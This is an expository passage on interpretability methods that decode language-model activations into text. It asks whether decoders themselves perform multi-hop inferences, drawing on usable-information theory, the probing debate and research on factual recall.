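# Whether generative decoders compute inferences the inspected language model never made

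## How a second language-model pass is used to read activations

Activation verbalization methods describe a language model's internal states in ordinary language. Each method takes a set of numbers from inside one run of a language model, inserts them into a second run, and collects the text that the second run generates. This lets a researcher ask a question about an internal state, such as "What is the model's goal?", and get a sentence in reply. Some replies contain a conclusion that takes several steps of reasoning to reach. Such a reply is evidence about how the model under study reasons if those steps happened in the first run, but if they happened in the second, the reading method supplied the conclusion.

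The *inspected model* is the language model whose internal states are being studied, and the *source prompt* is the text it processes. The *decoder* is the language model that receives those states and generates text about them. It is often a copy of the inspected model, and some papers call it a verbalizer. The *decoder prompt* is the text, often a question, that the decoder processes along with the inserted states.

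### Activations and patching

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3-8B, which is used in several of the experiments below). Each layer produces one vector for each token position, called the *activation* at that token and layer.

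Nearly all current language models are transformers, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, set out how a transformer layer changes an activation. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the rule is

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$. The attention term (Attn) brings in information from other token positions. The MLP term, short for multi-layer perceptron, works on each position separately and often retrieves stored facts. Both terms add to what is already there, so an activation is a running total: the original token vector plus the contributions of all layers so far. Researchers call this total the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the activation at the final position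 into probabilities for the next token.

Tokens in these models can attend only to earlier tokens, not later ones. The activation on the last token of a phrase is therefore the first that can hold information about the whole phrase, and researchers usually take their activations from there. This activation is a mixture that can include the token's identity, traces of the earlier text, facts the layers have retrieved and information for predicting the next word, and nothing in it marks where one ends and another begins.

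*Patching* means replacing or shifting an activation in one run using an activation from another. In a typical experiment, a researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" and on "The capital of Italy is", then copies the activation on "France" over the activation on "Italy". If the second answer changes from Rome to Paris, the copied activation carries information that the model uses to answer. Earlier studies mostly used patching to find the layers and positions where a piece of information is located. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) instead proposed patching the activation into a run whose prompt is designed to get the model to put the activation's content into words.

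### A two-hop question

In the same paper, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used questions such as "the current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic" to test whether patching can repair failed multi-step answers. They write each underlying fact as a subject, a relation and an object. Visual Basic is a product of Microsoft, and Microsoft's CEO is Satya Nadella. Microsoft is the object of the first fact and the subject of the second, so a reader who knows both facts can chain them.

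A question that requires such a chain is a *two-hop question*, and its unstated middle term, here Microsoft, is the *bridge entity*. The question includes Visual Basic and two relations, "company that created" and "current CEO of", but not Microsoft or Nadella. A person or model answering it must either find both or have seen the complete answer before.

### Patchscopes and SelfIE: decoders without training

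A Patchscope begins with an ordinary run of the inspected model on the source prompt. The researcher saves the activation at one layer and one token, and then chooses five settings for the second run:

- the decoder prompt;
- the position in that prompt whose activation the saved one will overwrite;
- a mapping, which is a function applied to the saved activation before it goes in;
- the decoder, which may be the inspected model again or a different one;
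- the decoder layer at which the overwriting happens.

When the inspected model and the decoder are the same model, the mapping can leave the activation unchanged. For different models, Ghandeharioun and colleagues fit an affine mapping (multiplying by a matrix, then adding a constant vector) to adapt the activation to the decoder. The decoder, which is not trained for this task, then continues its computation from the chosen layer upwards and generates text.

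The decoder's output depends largely on its prompt. One prompt is "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", with the saved activation placed over the question mark. The pattern of repetition leads the decoder to repeat whatever the activation stands for. Another prompt, "The largest city in x", is used to elicit an attribute. The researchers run the inspected model on an unrelated sentence that mentions the United States, place the activation from the word "States" over the "x", and check whether "New York City" appears in the next 20 tokens.

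A third kind of prompt lists a few names with short descriptions and leaves the last description for the model to complete. When this prompt was used to read activations on the final token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in the 13-billion-parameter model Vicuna, the generated text described a country in the United Kingdom for the first two layers, a royal title for layer 4, and Diana herself for layer 6. The activation on "Wales" seems to have incorporated the earlier words of the name gradually across these layers.

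On six of twelve tasks of the "largest city" type, the Patchscope extracted attributes from the model GPT-J significantly more accurately than a trained probe, a small classifier that researchers fit to predict one property from activations. The scoring helps the Patchscope somewhat, because an item counts as correct if the answer appears with *any* choice of decoder layer, while the probe makes only one prediction.

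In the "largest city" test, the source sentence need not ask about cities. The decoder prompt supplies that relation, and the decoder's remaining layers continue computing after the patch. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that this later computation can add information, so a correct output does not guarantee that the patched activation stored all the information in it. The design does prevent the source prompt from contributing anything further, since the decoder receives no other part of the source run.

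Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) developed a closely related method, *SelfIE*, at about the same time. Their decoder prompt consists of a placeholder followed by a request such as "Please repeat the previous message". The model runs a second time on this prompt, with the saved activation replacing the placeholder's own at a chosen layer each time the model generates a token. In most of their experiments, on the 70-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMA-2, they used five placeholders, overwrote all five with the same activation at layer 3, and began the decoder's reply with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:".

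They also noticed that the decoder tends to add details that the activation doesn't contain. An activation that contained only Mount Everest might yield "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", with the rest following from the words already generated. They therefore give each generated token a relevancy score, which is its probability with the activation in place minus its probability without it, given the same preceding words. A low score indicates that the token follows mainly from the preceding text. However, the score can't be used to tell whether the inspected model or the decoder made an inference. If a decoder produced only "Satya Nadella", the name would score highly whether the activation contained Nadella or only something that led the decoder to him.

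### LatentQA: a decoder trained on questions and answers

An activation from the middle of a model is an unfamiliar input for a decoder that was not trained to read activations. Barez and colleagues regard this as a key limitation of Patchscopes, because the patched vector can push the decoder into states unlike those it had in training, and information may get distorted or lost. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) instead train the decoder to answer open-ended questions about activations. They call this task LatentQA and the training method Latent Interpretation Tuning.

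Each training example starts with an instruction that gives the inspected model some trait, followed by an ordinary user message. For example, the reply to "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" might be "It be blue, matey". OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the instructions, the dialogues, and question-answer pairs about them, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate". The set has 16,732 examples: 4,670 built on goals, 3,359 on personas and 8,703 on information the instruction provides.

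The decoder begins as a copy of the inspected model. Pan and colleagues save activations from layer 15 of the inspected model, insert them at layer 0 of the decoder, and put the question after them. They then fine-tune the decoder to raise the probability of the correct answer, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They chose layers 15 and 0 after a sweep over layers, and they consider the choice sensible because middle layers hold the richest meaning and inserting activations at layer 0 gives the decoder as many steps as possible to process them. Those steps are meant for translating an unfamiliar vector into words, but they could equally serve for further inference.

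The methods also differ in how many activations they insert, as a side-by-side comparison in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) shows. Patchscopes and SelfIE insert the activation of a single token, while Latent Interpretation Tuning inserts the activations of every token in the chosen stretch of text. Inserting every token's activations creates a shortcut in training, because a decoder that receives the activations of the instruction can read the instruction's words from the residual stream. Pan and colleagues therefore sometimes withhold those activations and supply only the ones from the user message. These still carry some information about the instruction, because the message's tokens attend to the instruction's tokens.

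Some of the training questions are about what the instruction was. Others are about what follows from it, such as how a model with a given goal would respond to a stressed user. The decoder is therefore trained to state an instruction's implications as well as its contents. One of the paper's demonstrations is similar to the Visual Basic question. A hidden instruction tells the inspected model to pretend to be Claude Shannon, and the user asks for a sentence with the word "antidote". From the activations of the user's message alone, the decoder names the model's "most famous discovery" as information theory and entropy. This answer requires identifying Shannon and recalling what he discovered, and each step had to happen in one of the two models.

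Training the decoder greatly improved accuracy. At extracting a subject's attributes from a model's activations, the LatentQA decoder beat earlier untrained systems by 38.2 percentage points on average, and linear probes by 32.2.

### Activation Oracles: the same design with broader training

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) keeps the question-and-answer format and aims for a decoder that can handle questions far from its training data. The decoder prompt gives the activations' layer number, then one placeholder token per activation, then a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". The input can range from a single activation to a long sequence.

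The insertion takes place after the decoder's second layer, and it shifts the placeholder's activation where Patchscopes would replace it:

$$a_{\text{new}} = a + \frac{\lVert a \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert}\, v$$

Here $v$ is the activation from the inspected model, $a$ is the decoder's own activation at the placeholder, and the double bars stand for a vector's length. Dividing $v$ by its length keeps only its direction. Multiplying by the length of $a$ then gives the incoming vector the same size as the one it joins. Activations from different layers can differ greatly in length, and this step puts them all on one scale. Karvonen and colleagues first tried plain replacement, and found that the lengths of activations grew out of control during training, by a factor of about 100,000 at this layer. (For one of their four models, Claude Haiku 3.5, they did use replacement, at layer 0.)

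The training set has about 1 million examples, or 65 million tokens, of three kinds. About 64,000 come from the LatentQA data of Pan and colleagues. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions about sentiment, grammatical tense, the truth of a statement and similar properties, adapted from seven existing classification datasets. The remaining 600,000 need no human or machine labels. In these, the decoder receives activations from a passage of web text or conversation and must predict the tokens that came just before or after. The activations come from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up the inspected model. For the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, training took ten hours on a single H100 processor.

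The oracle answers the user's question in free text. In one test, the inspected models had been fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle had never before been given activations from a fine-tuned model, yet it named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle does not show the reasoning behind its answers, and that it often answers even when its confidence is low because it was not trained to express uncertainty.

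### Natural language autoencoders: descriptions without questions

An autoencoder compresses its input and then reconstructs it from the compressed form. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use text as the compressed form. Their system, developed at Anthropic, has two parts, both initialised from the inspected model.

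The *activation verbalizer* is the decoder. It receives a single activation inside a fixed prompt that asks for a description, and it generates a few short paragraphs. The *activation reconstructor* receives only those paragraphs and has to produce the original activation. It consists of the inspected model's layers up to the one under study, plus a learned affine map that turns the activation on the last token into an estimate. Training reduces the reconstruction loss

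$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|_2^2\right]$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $z$ is the verbalizer's description of it, and $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the estimate that the reconstructor makes from the description. The loss is the squared distance between original and estimate, averaged over many activations and descriptions.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict activations from their descriptions. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It samples several descriptions of the same activation and gets a higher reward for those that lead to a closer reconstruction. Starting this process from plain copies of the inspected model failed because the verbalizer produced nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both parts on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to list the features of a passage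 that a language model would need to predict the next words. The system accounted for 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations after this warm start, and 60 to 80% after reinforcement learning.

The verbalizer never receives a question, so its prompt contains no hint of the answer a researcher hopes for, but the loss does not reward descriptions for being true. A later design, *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), also uses no question. A trained adapter converts the activation on the last token of a text into several "soft tokens", vectors that fill the positions of ordinary token vectors in the decoder's input. Training updates the adapter and a set of LoRA matrices but leaves the decoder's original weights fixed.

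### What "target" means in each paper

These papers use the terms "target model" and "target prompt" differently. Ghandeharioun and colleagues use them for the decoder and the text it processes, while Karvonen and colleagues use them for the inspected model and the text that model processes.

| Work | Name for the inspected model | Name for the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Ghandeharioun and colleagues | source model | target model |
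| Chen and colleagues | the model in its original forward pass | the same model in its interpretation forward pass |
| Pan and colleagues | target LLM | decoder LLM |
| Karvonen and colleagues | target model | Activation Oracle |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | target LLM | activation verbalizer |
| Li and colleagues | target model | verbalizer |
| *Faithful Activation Verbalization* | donor model | inverter (adapter and decoder together) |

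In what follows, "inspected model" and "decoder" replace all of these names, and "target" appears only inside quotations.

### Two explanations of one correct answer

Suppose the inspected model processes the words "the current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic". A researcher takes the last token's activation from a middle layer, inserts it into a decoder, and prompts the decoder to name the person the text refers to. The decoder replies "Satya Nadella".

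One explanation is that the inspected model had made both hops by that layer, first retrieving Microsoft as the creator of Visual Basic and then going from Microsoft to Nadella. It had added the result to the activation, so the decoder only had to put the name into words.

The other explanation is *decoder composition*, in which the decoder carried out a reasoning step that the inspected model did not. The activation may have held Visual Basic and the two relations, before the inspected model had made either hop. Or it may have held Microsoft and the relation "current CEO of", with one hop left. The decoder then completed the chain in its own layers, using facts stored in its weights. If the decoder started as a copy of the inspected model, it stores much the same facts, so the reply is "Satya Nadella" under either explanation.

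## When an inference is in an activation and when it can only be derived from it

The reply "Satya Nadella" shows that the activation contained enough to lead the decoder to that name. How far the inspected model had got by then is a separate matter, and claims about it range from weak to strong:

1. A reader can recover the premises from the activation. For the Visual Basic question, this means that the activation identifies Visual Basic and the relations "company that created" and "current CEO of".
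2. The activation represents the bridge entity. The model has retrieved Microsoft.
3. The activation represents the answer. Nadella is in it, for whatever reason.
4. The activation represents the answer because the question called for it. If the prompt had asked for the company's headquarters instead, Nadella would be missing or much fainter.
5. The model goes on to use the answer. Later layers take Nadella from the activation, and the model's output depends on it.

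A "reader" here is anything that produces a prediction or text from an activation, whether a small probe or a full decoder.

Each claim can be true while the next one is false. For example, an activation can represent Nadella even if no later layer reads that information. The order is only approximate, because a stronger claim does not always imply the weaker ones. A model trained on the whole question and its answer might retrieve Nadella directly, without representing Microsoft. A model that has retrieved Microsoft no longer needs Visual Basic and may discard it.

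The distinction between representing information and using it is well known from work on probes. Barez and colleagues point out that an activation can encode "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later computation reads. *Before the Choice* (2026), which proposes standards of evidence for claims that a model represents its future choices, cites a 2021 study by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes accurately predicted properties that the model did not need for its task. Showing that a model uses the information requires an intervention. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes one such intervention, amnesic probing, in which Elazar and colleagues removed the information associated with a property from the activations and measured how the model's behaviour changed.

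### Explicit and implicit representation

Philosophers and cognitive scientists similarly distinguish information that a system represents explicitly from information that it has only implicitly. Kirsh's *When Is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990) describes computation as the process that makes implicit information explicit. The expression ∛125 determines the number 5 but is not explicitly about 5, and calculating the root makes the 5 explicit. "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic" is related to "Satya Nadella" in much the same way, except that getting from one to the other requires facts about companies as well as rules.

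*Mental Explicitness* (Steiner, 2005) compares two competing accounts of what makes a representation explicit. On the classical account of Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, a system represents something explicitly if a distinct physical unit encodes it, much as a printed word does. On the procedural account, which Steiner attributes to Kirsh, Andy Clark and others, explicitness depends on how easily the system can access the information and in how many ways it can use it.

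Kirsh reaches this view by asking what makes printed words explicit. A word has a definite location, keeps its meaning when moved, and has a determinate meaning, and anyone who knows the language understands it immediately. Brains and neural networks spread information over many units, so the first three properties are hard to find in them. The fourth, immediate access, is easier to apply. Kirsh's version requires, among other things, that the system can read a symbol in constant time, meaning the time does not grow with the size of the problem.

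On the procedural account, explicitness comes in degrees and depends on the reader, which suits activations well. A decoder may need one layer to get from an activation to the word "Microsoft" and many more to get from there to "Nadella", and another decoder may need a different number of layers for each step.

Steiner objects that the account blurs the difference between information a system can access and information it is accessing. On that account, general knowledge stored in a network's connection weights would count as explicit whenever the network could easily retrieve it, even while the network is doing something else. This objection is especially important for decoders because the inspected model's weights store the fact that Nadella runs Microsoft, whatever text the model is processing. The model may not have retrieved the fact even if it could do so quickly, and a decoder copied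 from the same model can retrieve it just as quickly.

Steiner's definition distinguishes an inference that is in an activation from one that can only be derived from it. A system explicitly represents a content at a given time if there is a distinct physical structure whose occurrence at that time has the function of carrying the content. Distinct structures can share units, as long as their whole patterns differ. The definition can therefore apply to an activation, where every content shares the same few thousand numbers. Microsoft and Visual Basic can both be present there if each contributes along its own direction. The definition also depends on use, because a leftover component that no later layer uses hardly has the function of carrying anything.

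### The data-processing inequality

Information theory offers a precise sense in which an activation contains information about an answer, but the sense is a weak one. Let $Y$ be the answer and $R$ the activation, both varying from prompt to prompt. The entropy $H(Y)$ measures, in bits, how uncertain the answer is before anyone looks at the activation, and $H(Y \mid R)$ measures the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Their difference is the mutual information:

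$$I(Y;R) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R)$$

The data-processing inequality states that for any function $c$,

$$I(Y;c(R)) \le I(Y;R)$$

Processing can lose information about $Y$ but can never add any.

An activation is itself the product of processing, because a model with fixed weights computes it from the source prompt $S$. It follows that $I(Y;R) \le I(Y;S)$, so the activation holds no more information about the answer than the prompt does. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, showed that the activations of a whole sentence hold exactly as much. They worked with BERT, an earlier language model, and assumed only that no two sentences produce the same activations. In that case some function $\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}$ recovers the sentence from its activations, and applying the inequality twice gives

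$$I(Y;S) \ge I(Y;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \ge I(Y;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))) = I(Y;S)$$

The two ends are equal, so everything in between must be equal too.

For the Visual Basic question, mutual information can't show whether or when the model makes a hop. As long as the facts about companies stay fixed, the wording of the question determines the answer, so the text and the token vectors before the first layer already contain all the information about the answer. The mutual information between a single token's activation and the answer can rise through the layers as attention brings in earlier words. It reaches its maximum once the activation identifies the question, and it stays there whether or not the model ever retrieves Microsoft or Nadella.

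*Before the Choice* accepts this limit and takes as its research question how a model organises and uses information that the input already determines. It also treats a comparison with what the input alone allows as part of defining what an experiment measures. The same concern applies to decoders, since Li and colleagues found tasks on which descriptions of activations seemed to provide nothing that the decoder could not get from the source text.

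The inequality also limits the decoder's reply, $D$. Since $I(S;D) \le I(S;R)$, the reply can carry no more information about the source prompt than the activation does. A decoder can't reliably report the user's third sentence if the activation retains no information about it. But the inequality doesn't limit what the decoder can infer from the information that remains. Once an activation identifies the question, the answer "Satya Nadella" is a function of that activation, and a decoder that has learned the relevant facts can compute it without adding any information about the source prompt.

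### Usable information

Mutual information doesn't account for how much computation it takes to extract the information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, so the messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, even though they are useless to anyone who can't break the cipher.

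Xu and colleagues therefore begin with a set $\mathcal{V}$ of functions that the reader is able to apply. Each function $f$ takes an observation $x$, or no observation (written $\varnothing$), and returns a probability for every possible value of $Y$. The remaining uncertainty is the smallest average penalty that any function in the set can achieve:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right], \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[\varnothing](y)\right]$$

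The penalty $-\log f[x](y)$ is small when the function gave a high probability to the value that turned out to be right. *Usable information* is the improvement that comes from seeing $X$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Usable information is never negative, because the definition always lets the reader ignore $X$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear predictions with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, it equals the variance of $Y$ times $R^2$, the share of the variance that the best linear regression explains.

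Usable information does not obey the data-processing inequality, because computation can create it. If $t$ is the decryption procedure and $\mathcal{V}$ is a class of ordinary language-processing functions, then $I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y)$ is close to zero and $I_{\mathcal{V}}(t(X) \to Y)$ is greater. The measure therefore fits what a model's layers do much better, since a layer that retrieves Microsoft creates usable information for any reader who could not have retrieved it alone. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that an activation that encodes something in a highly nonlinear form can hold a lot of total information about it but very little usable information.

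A drawback of measuring usable information is that the result depends on the reader as well as the activation. Suppose an activation contains Microsoft and the relation "current CEO of", but not Nadella. It has plenty of usable information about the answer for a decoder whose weights store the names of chief executives, but almost none for a reader that has no knowledge of companies and no chance to learn. The activation and the inspected model's computation are the same in both cases, yet the decoder with more knowledge will score higher on such questions.

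A conditional form of the measure is closer to what a researcher wants to know. It measures how much information a reader can use from one variable beyond what another provides. If the first variable is the activation and the second is the source text, the measure shows whether the activation helps a reader who also has the text. This is close to the comparison that Li and colleagues made with decoders. A positive result would not show whether the activation supplied the answer or an intermediate step, such as the bridge entity.

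### Strong probes and weak probes

Before generative decoders, researchers read activations with probes and debated which probes to use. The common advice was to keep them simple, so that a good score would reflect the activations rather than the probe's own computation. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang asked whether an accurate probe had found linguistic structure in the activations or had merely learned the task, and they proposed control tasks with random labels to help distinguish the two.

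Pimentel and colleagues called this a false dichotomy and argued for the strongest probe available. A probe $q$ assigns a probability to each label, and its average penalty, the cross-entropy $H_q(Y \mid R)$, equals the true uncertainty $H(Y \mid R)$ plus an error term that is never negative. Therefore

$$I(Y;R) \ge H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid R)$$

Every probe underestimates the mutual information, and a better probe underestimates it by less. A deliberately weak probe just misses some of the information. Pimentel and colleagues added that nobody had a good measure of simplicity. Counting layers doesn't work, because a network with one hidden layer can represent any function of its inputs (over a bounded range) if the layer is wide enough. They also saw no reason to penalise probes for memorising, since memorising words is part of knowing a language.

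Pimentel and colleagues then applied their advice to BERT in eleven languages, training 50 networks for each estimate and keeping the best. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. On labelling parts of speech, BERT's activations yielded more information than fastText in only five of the eleven languages. On labelling grammatical dependencies, BERT did better in all eleven, but by 12% at most. Some of the part-of-speech differences were negative, which the data-processing inequality rules out for the true values. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning the required functions from limited training data. The results therefore depended partly on how hard the information was to extract, even with strong probes.

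Pimentel and colleagues' theorem about BERT poses a deeper problem for the strong-probe position. If a sentence's activations hold exactly as much information as the sentence, a perfect probe measures how far sentences determine their grammatical labels. That is a fact about language, and the result would be the same for any model that gives different sentences different activations. Pimentel and colleagues drew this conclusion themselves and recommended that the field instead study how easily information can be extracted, although they did not define this.

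The same idea supports the use of weak probes. The layers above an activation can do only limited further computation, so information that a simple probe can extract is more likely to be in a form that the rest of the model can use. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and credit it to Saphra and Lopez. Zhu and Rudzicz narrowed the dispute in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) by showing that the random labels proposed by Hewitt and Liang and the altered activations proposed by Pimentel and colleagues work equally well as controls, provided that the control is randomised. With either control, a probe's score relative to the control is more informative than its raw score.

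*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proposes a test for which kinds of probe make sense. It considers two models that behave identically but whose internal coordinates differ by an affine map. Any property that can be read off one model's behaviour can also be read off the other's, so a good probe for the first model should have a counterpart of the same kind for the second. Linear probes pass this test because an affine map followed by a linear probe is another linear probe. Polynomials up to any fixed degree also pass, but probes restricted to a single coordinate fail. The test excludes some arbitrary choices, but by itself it does not settle whether a probe should be allowed to multiply two coordinates.

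A generative decoder, with billions of parameters, many layers of its own and a large store of facts, is about as powerful as a tool for reading activations can be. By Pimentel's argument, this makes it the right kind of tool for finding out everything that can be learned from an activation. But its power also makes it harder to tell whether the inspected model made a particular inference, because the decoder can make that inference itself.

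### Two small examples

Suppose an activation stores two bits, $a$ and $b$, in separate directions. The bits are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The model has done nothing with them except store them. Their exclusive-or is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match.

A linear reader predicts the exclusive-or as a weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ plus a constant. When $a$ is 0, the exclusive-or is 1 half of the time, and when $a$ is 1 the same is true. The same goes for $b$. Neither bit is any help alone, so the best weights are zero and the reader predicts one half in every case. This is chance performance, and the usable information for a linear reader is zero, although the mutual information is a full bit. (Accuracy can be a misleading score here. A straight line can put three of the four combinations on the correct side, so a linear classifier chosen for accuracy can reach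 75%.)

A network with two hidden units is perfect. It computes

$$\max(0,\,a+b) - 2\max(0,\,a+b-1)$$

which is 0 when both bits are 0, 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 again when both are 1.

Someone who relied on the network's score might wrongly conclude that the model had compared the two bits, when the comparison took place in the network. The linear reader leads to the right conclusion because it fails on this activation and would succeed if a later layer of the model computed the exclusive-or and wrote the result along a separate direction.

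This makes a simple reader look like the solution, but multiplication shows that it can mislead as well. Let the activation store two digits, again called $a$ and $b$, each equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 9 and independent of the other. Again the model only stores them. Their product can be written as

$$ab = 4.5a + 4.5b - 20.25 + (a-4.5)(b-4.5)$$

where 4.5 is the average digit. A linear reader can produce everything except the last term, and it can't predict any of that term, because the term is uncorrelated with both digits. Each digit has a variance of 8.25. The linear part therefore has a variance of $2 \times 4.5^2 \times 8.25 = 334.125$, and the last term has a variance of $8.25^2 = 68.0625$. Together they make 402.1875, the variance of the product, so the linear reader explains

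$$R^2 = \frac{334.125}{402.1875} \approx 0.83$$

or about 83% of the variance, though nobody has multiplied anything. The individual estimates are poor: 47.25 for 7 × 8, and 20.25 for 0 × 9. The score is high because larger digits tend to have larger products, and adding the digits together is enough to pick up that tendency.

Storing the digits differently doesn't remove the problem. If each of the ten values had its own direction, a linear reader could assign any contribution to each value of $a$ and each value of $b$, but it would still have to add the two contributions, and the best sum is the one above. The score does depend on the range of the digits. If they ran from −4 to 4, their average would be zero and a linear reader would explain none of the variance. A score of 0.83 can therefore reflect the choice of test numbers rather than anything the model has computed.

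The score is informative only when compared with the score that the stored digits alone would give, which in this example is also 0.83. A better target is the leftover term, $(a-4.5)(b-4.5)$. A linear reader can't predict this term at all from separately stored digits, so if it can predict the term from an activation, the model has already combined the two digits in some way.

Even a simple reader such as a linear probe can also make a factual inference itself. Suppose Microsoft, Apple and other companies each have their own direction in an activation. A linear probe trained to name chief executives can learn from its training labels to output "Nadella" for the Microsoft direction and "Cook" for the Apple direction. The probe then makes the step from company to chief executive itself. This step requires no nonlinear computation, so restricting the probe to linear functions does not prevent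 it.

### Facts that a model retrieves before anyone asks

The claims listed at the start of this section distinguish an activation that represents the answer from one that represents it because the question called for it. The distinction matters because language models retrieve facts about an entity as soon as they read its name, a process called *attribute enrichment*. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied it in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, using GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). They used about 1,200 simple factual prompts for each model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", keeping only prompts that the model completed correctly.

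Geva and colleagues examined what the activation on the last token of a name contains. They applied the model's final output matrix to it, as if it came from the last layer, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" these included "Marvel", "Ultron", "Tony" and "Stark". They then counted how many of the 50 also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. The share was 4.1% for GPT-2 and 11.5% for GPT-J when they used the average of the name's original token vectors, before any layer had run.

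Most of the added information came from the early MLP layers. Cancelling their contributions in GPT-2 cut the share by about 88%, while cancelling those of attention cut it by less than 30%. In a prompt like "Beats Music is owned by", the model adds this information to the activation on "Music" regardless of the words that follow, because tokens can't attend to later tokens.

The model uses the relation later, at the last token of the prompt. Information from the words that express the relation reaches this position first, and information from the subject follows in the middle and upper layers. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the attention update of at least one layer had the model's eventual answer as its top token. Geva and colleagues found that the answer's average rank at the subject was 999.5, in a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so attention was not simply copying a word that was already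 prominent there. Enrichment still contributed, since successful extractions fell by up to half when they gave the attention layers an early, unenriched version of the subject's activations.

If the activation on "Microsoft" already contains the name of the company's chief executive before the model reads any question, has the model inferred Nadella from Microsoft?

There are good reasons to answer yes. The name does not appear in the text, and the model's own layers have retrieved it from the weights and added it to the activation. In Kirsh's terms, computation has made something implicit explicit. Steiner's distinction between accessible and accessed information also supports this answer, since the model has retrieved the fact and is not merely able to. A decoder that reports "Nadella" from such an activation has not supplied the fact from its own memory. The model also uses enriched activations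 when it answers, as the drop in extractions shows.

One reason to answer no is that the model would have added Nadella's name in any sentence that began with "Microsoft", including one about office software or the weather in Seattle. The addition doesn't depend on the relation "current CEO of", so it can't be a step from that relation to an answer. Nadella would also be one of many candidates at the subject. If a typical answer ranks around 1,000th there, something still has to pick it out. In Geva's experiments, the inspected model did that with attention after the relation had arrived. In a decoding experiment where the relation appears only in the decoder prompt, the decoder selects the answer.

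The way Geva and colleagues measured enrichment is also a reason to interpret their results cautiously. They count a token as an attribute if it occurs in Wikipedia text about the subject, so "Nadella" would count for Microsoft even if the activation did not encode that he runs the company. Some top tokens are even more loosely related to the subject. Those for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, include "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2, and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one attention head had the link between subject and answer in its parameters, so part of the fact may enter only when the model extracts the answer. Geva and colleagues also acknowledge that applying the output matrix to middle layers is only an approximate way of reading them.

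The second answer is better for claims about reasoning, because reasoning from a question to an answer has to depend on the question, and enrichment does not. Enrichment does show that the inspected model has retrieved a fact, or at least an association. That is less than an inference, but more than the model would have to do if the decoder composed the answer from bare premises.

The same caution applies to the bridge entity. Geva and colleagues found "Google" among the top tokens for "Chromecast" in GPT-J, so a model that reads "the CEO of the company that makes Chromecast" may represent Google simply because it has read "Chromecast". Finding the bridge entity in an activation is therefore weak evidence that the model has begun to work through the question.

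In the Visual Basic question, both relations come before the name, so the model has already processed "the current CEO of the company that created" by the time it reaches "Basic". The activation there can therefore reflect the question as well as ordinary enrichment. To separate the two, a researcher would have to read the same token after different openings, such as "the headquarters of the company that created Visual Basic". If Nadella is just as easy to read after this opening, the question about the CEO is not the reason he can be read there.

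## The argument from a correct decoded answer to an inference by the inspected model

When a decoder replies "Satya Nadella", it is tempting to conclude that the inspected model had worked out the answer. The reasoning behind this conclusion has five steps:

1. The reply is correct.
2. Nadella's name does not appear in the source prompt.
3. The decoder received only an activation from the source run and a decoder prompt.
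4. Therefore, the answer came from the activation.
5. Therefore, the inspected model had inferred the answer.

A researcher can check the three premises, and in many experiments they are true. Neither conclusion follows from them.

### What the premises establish

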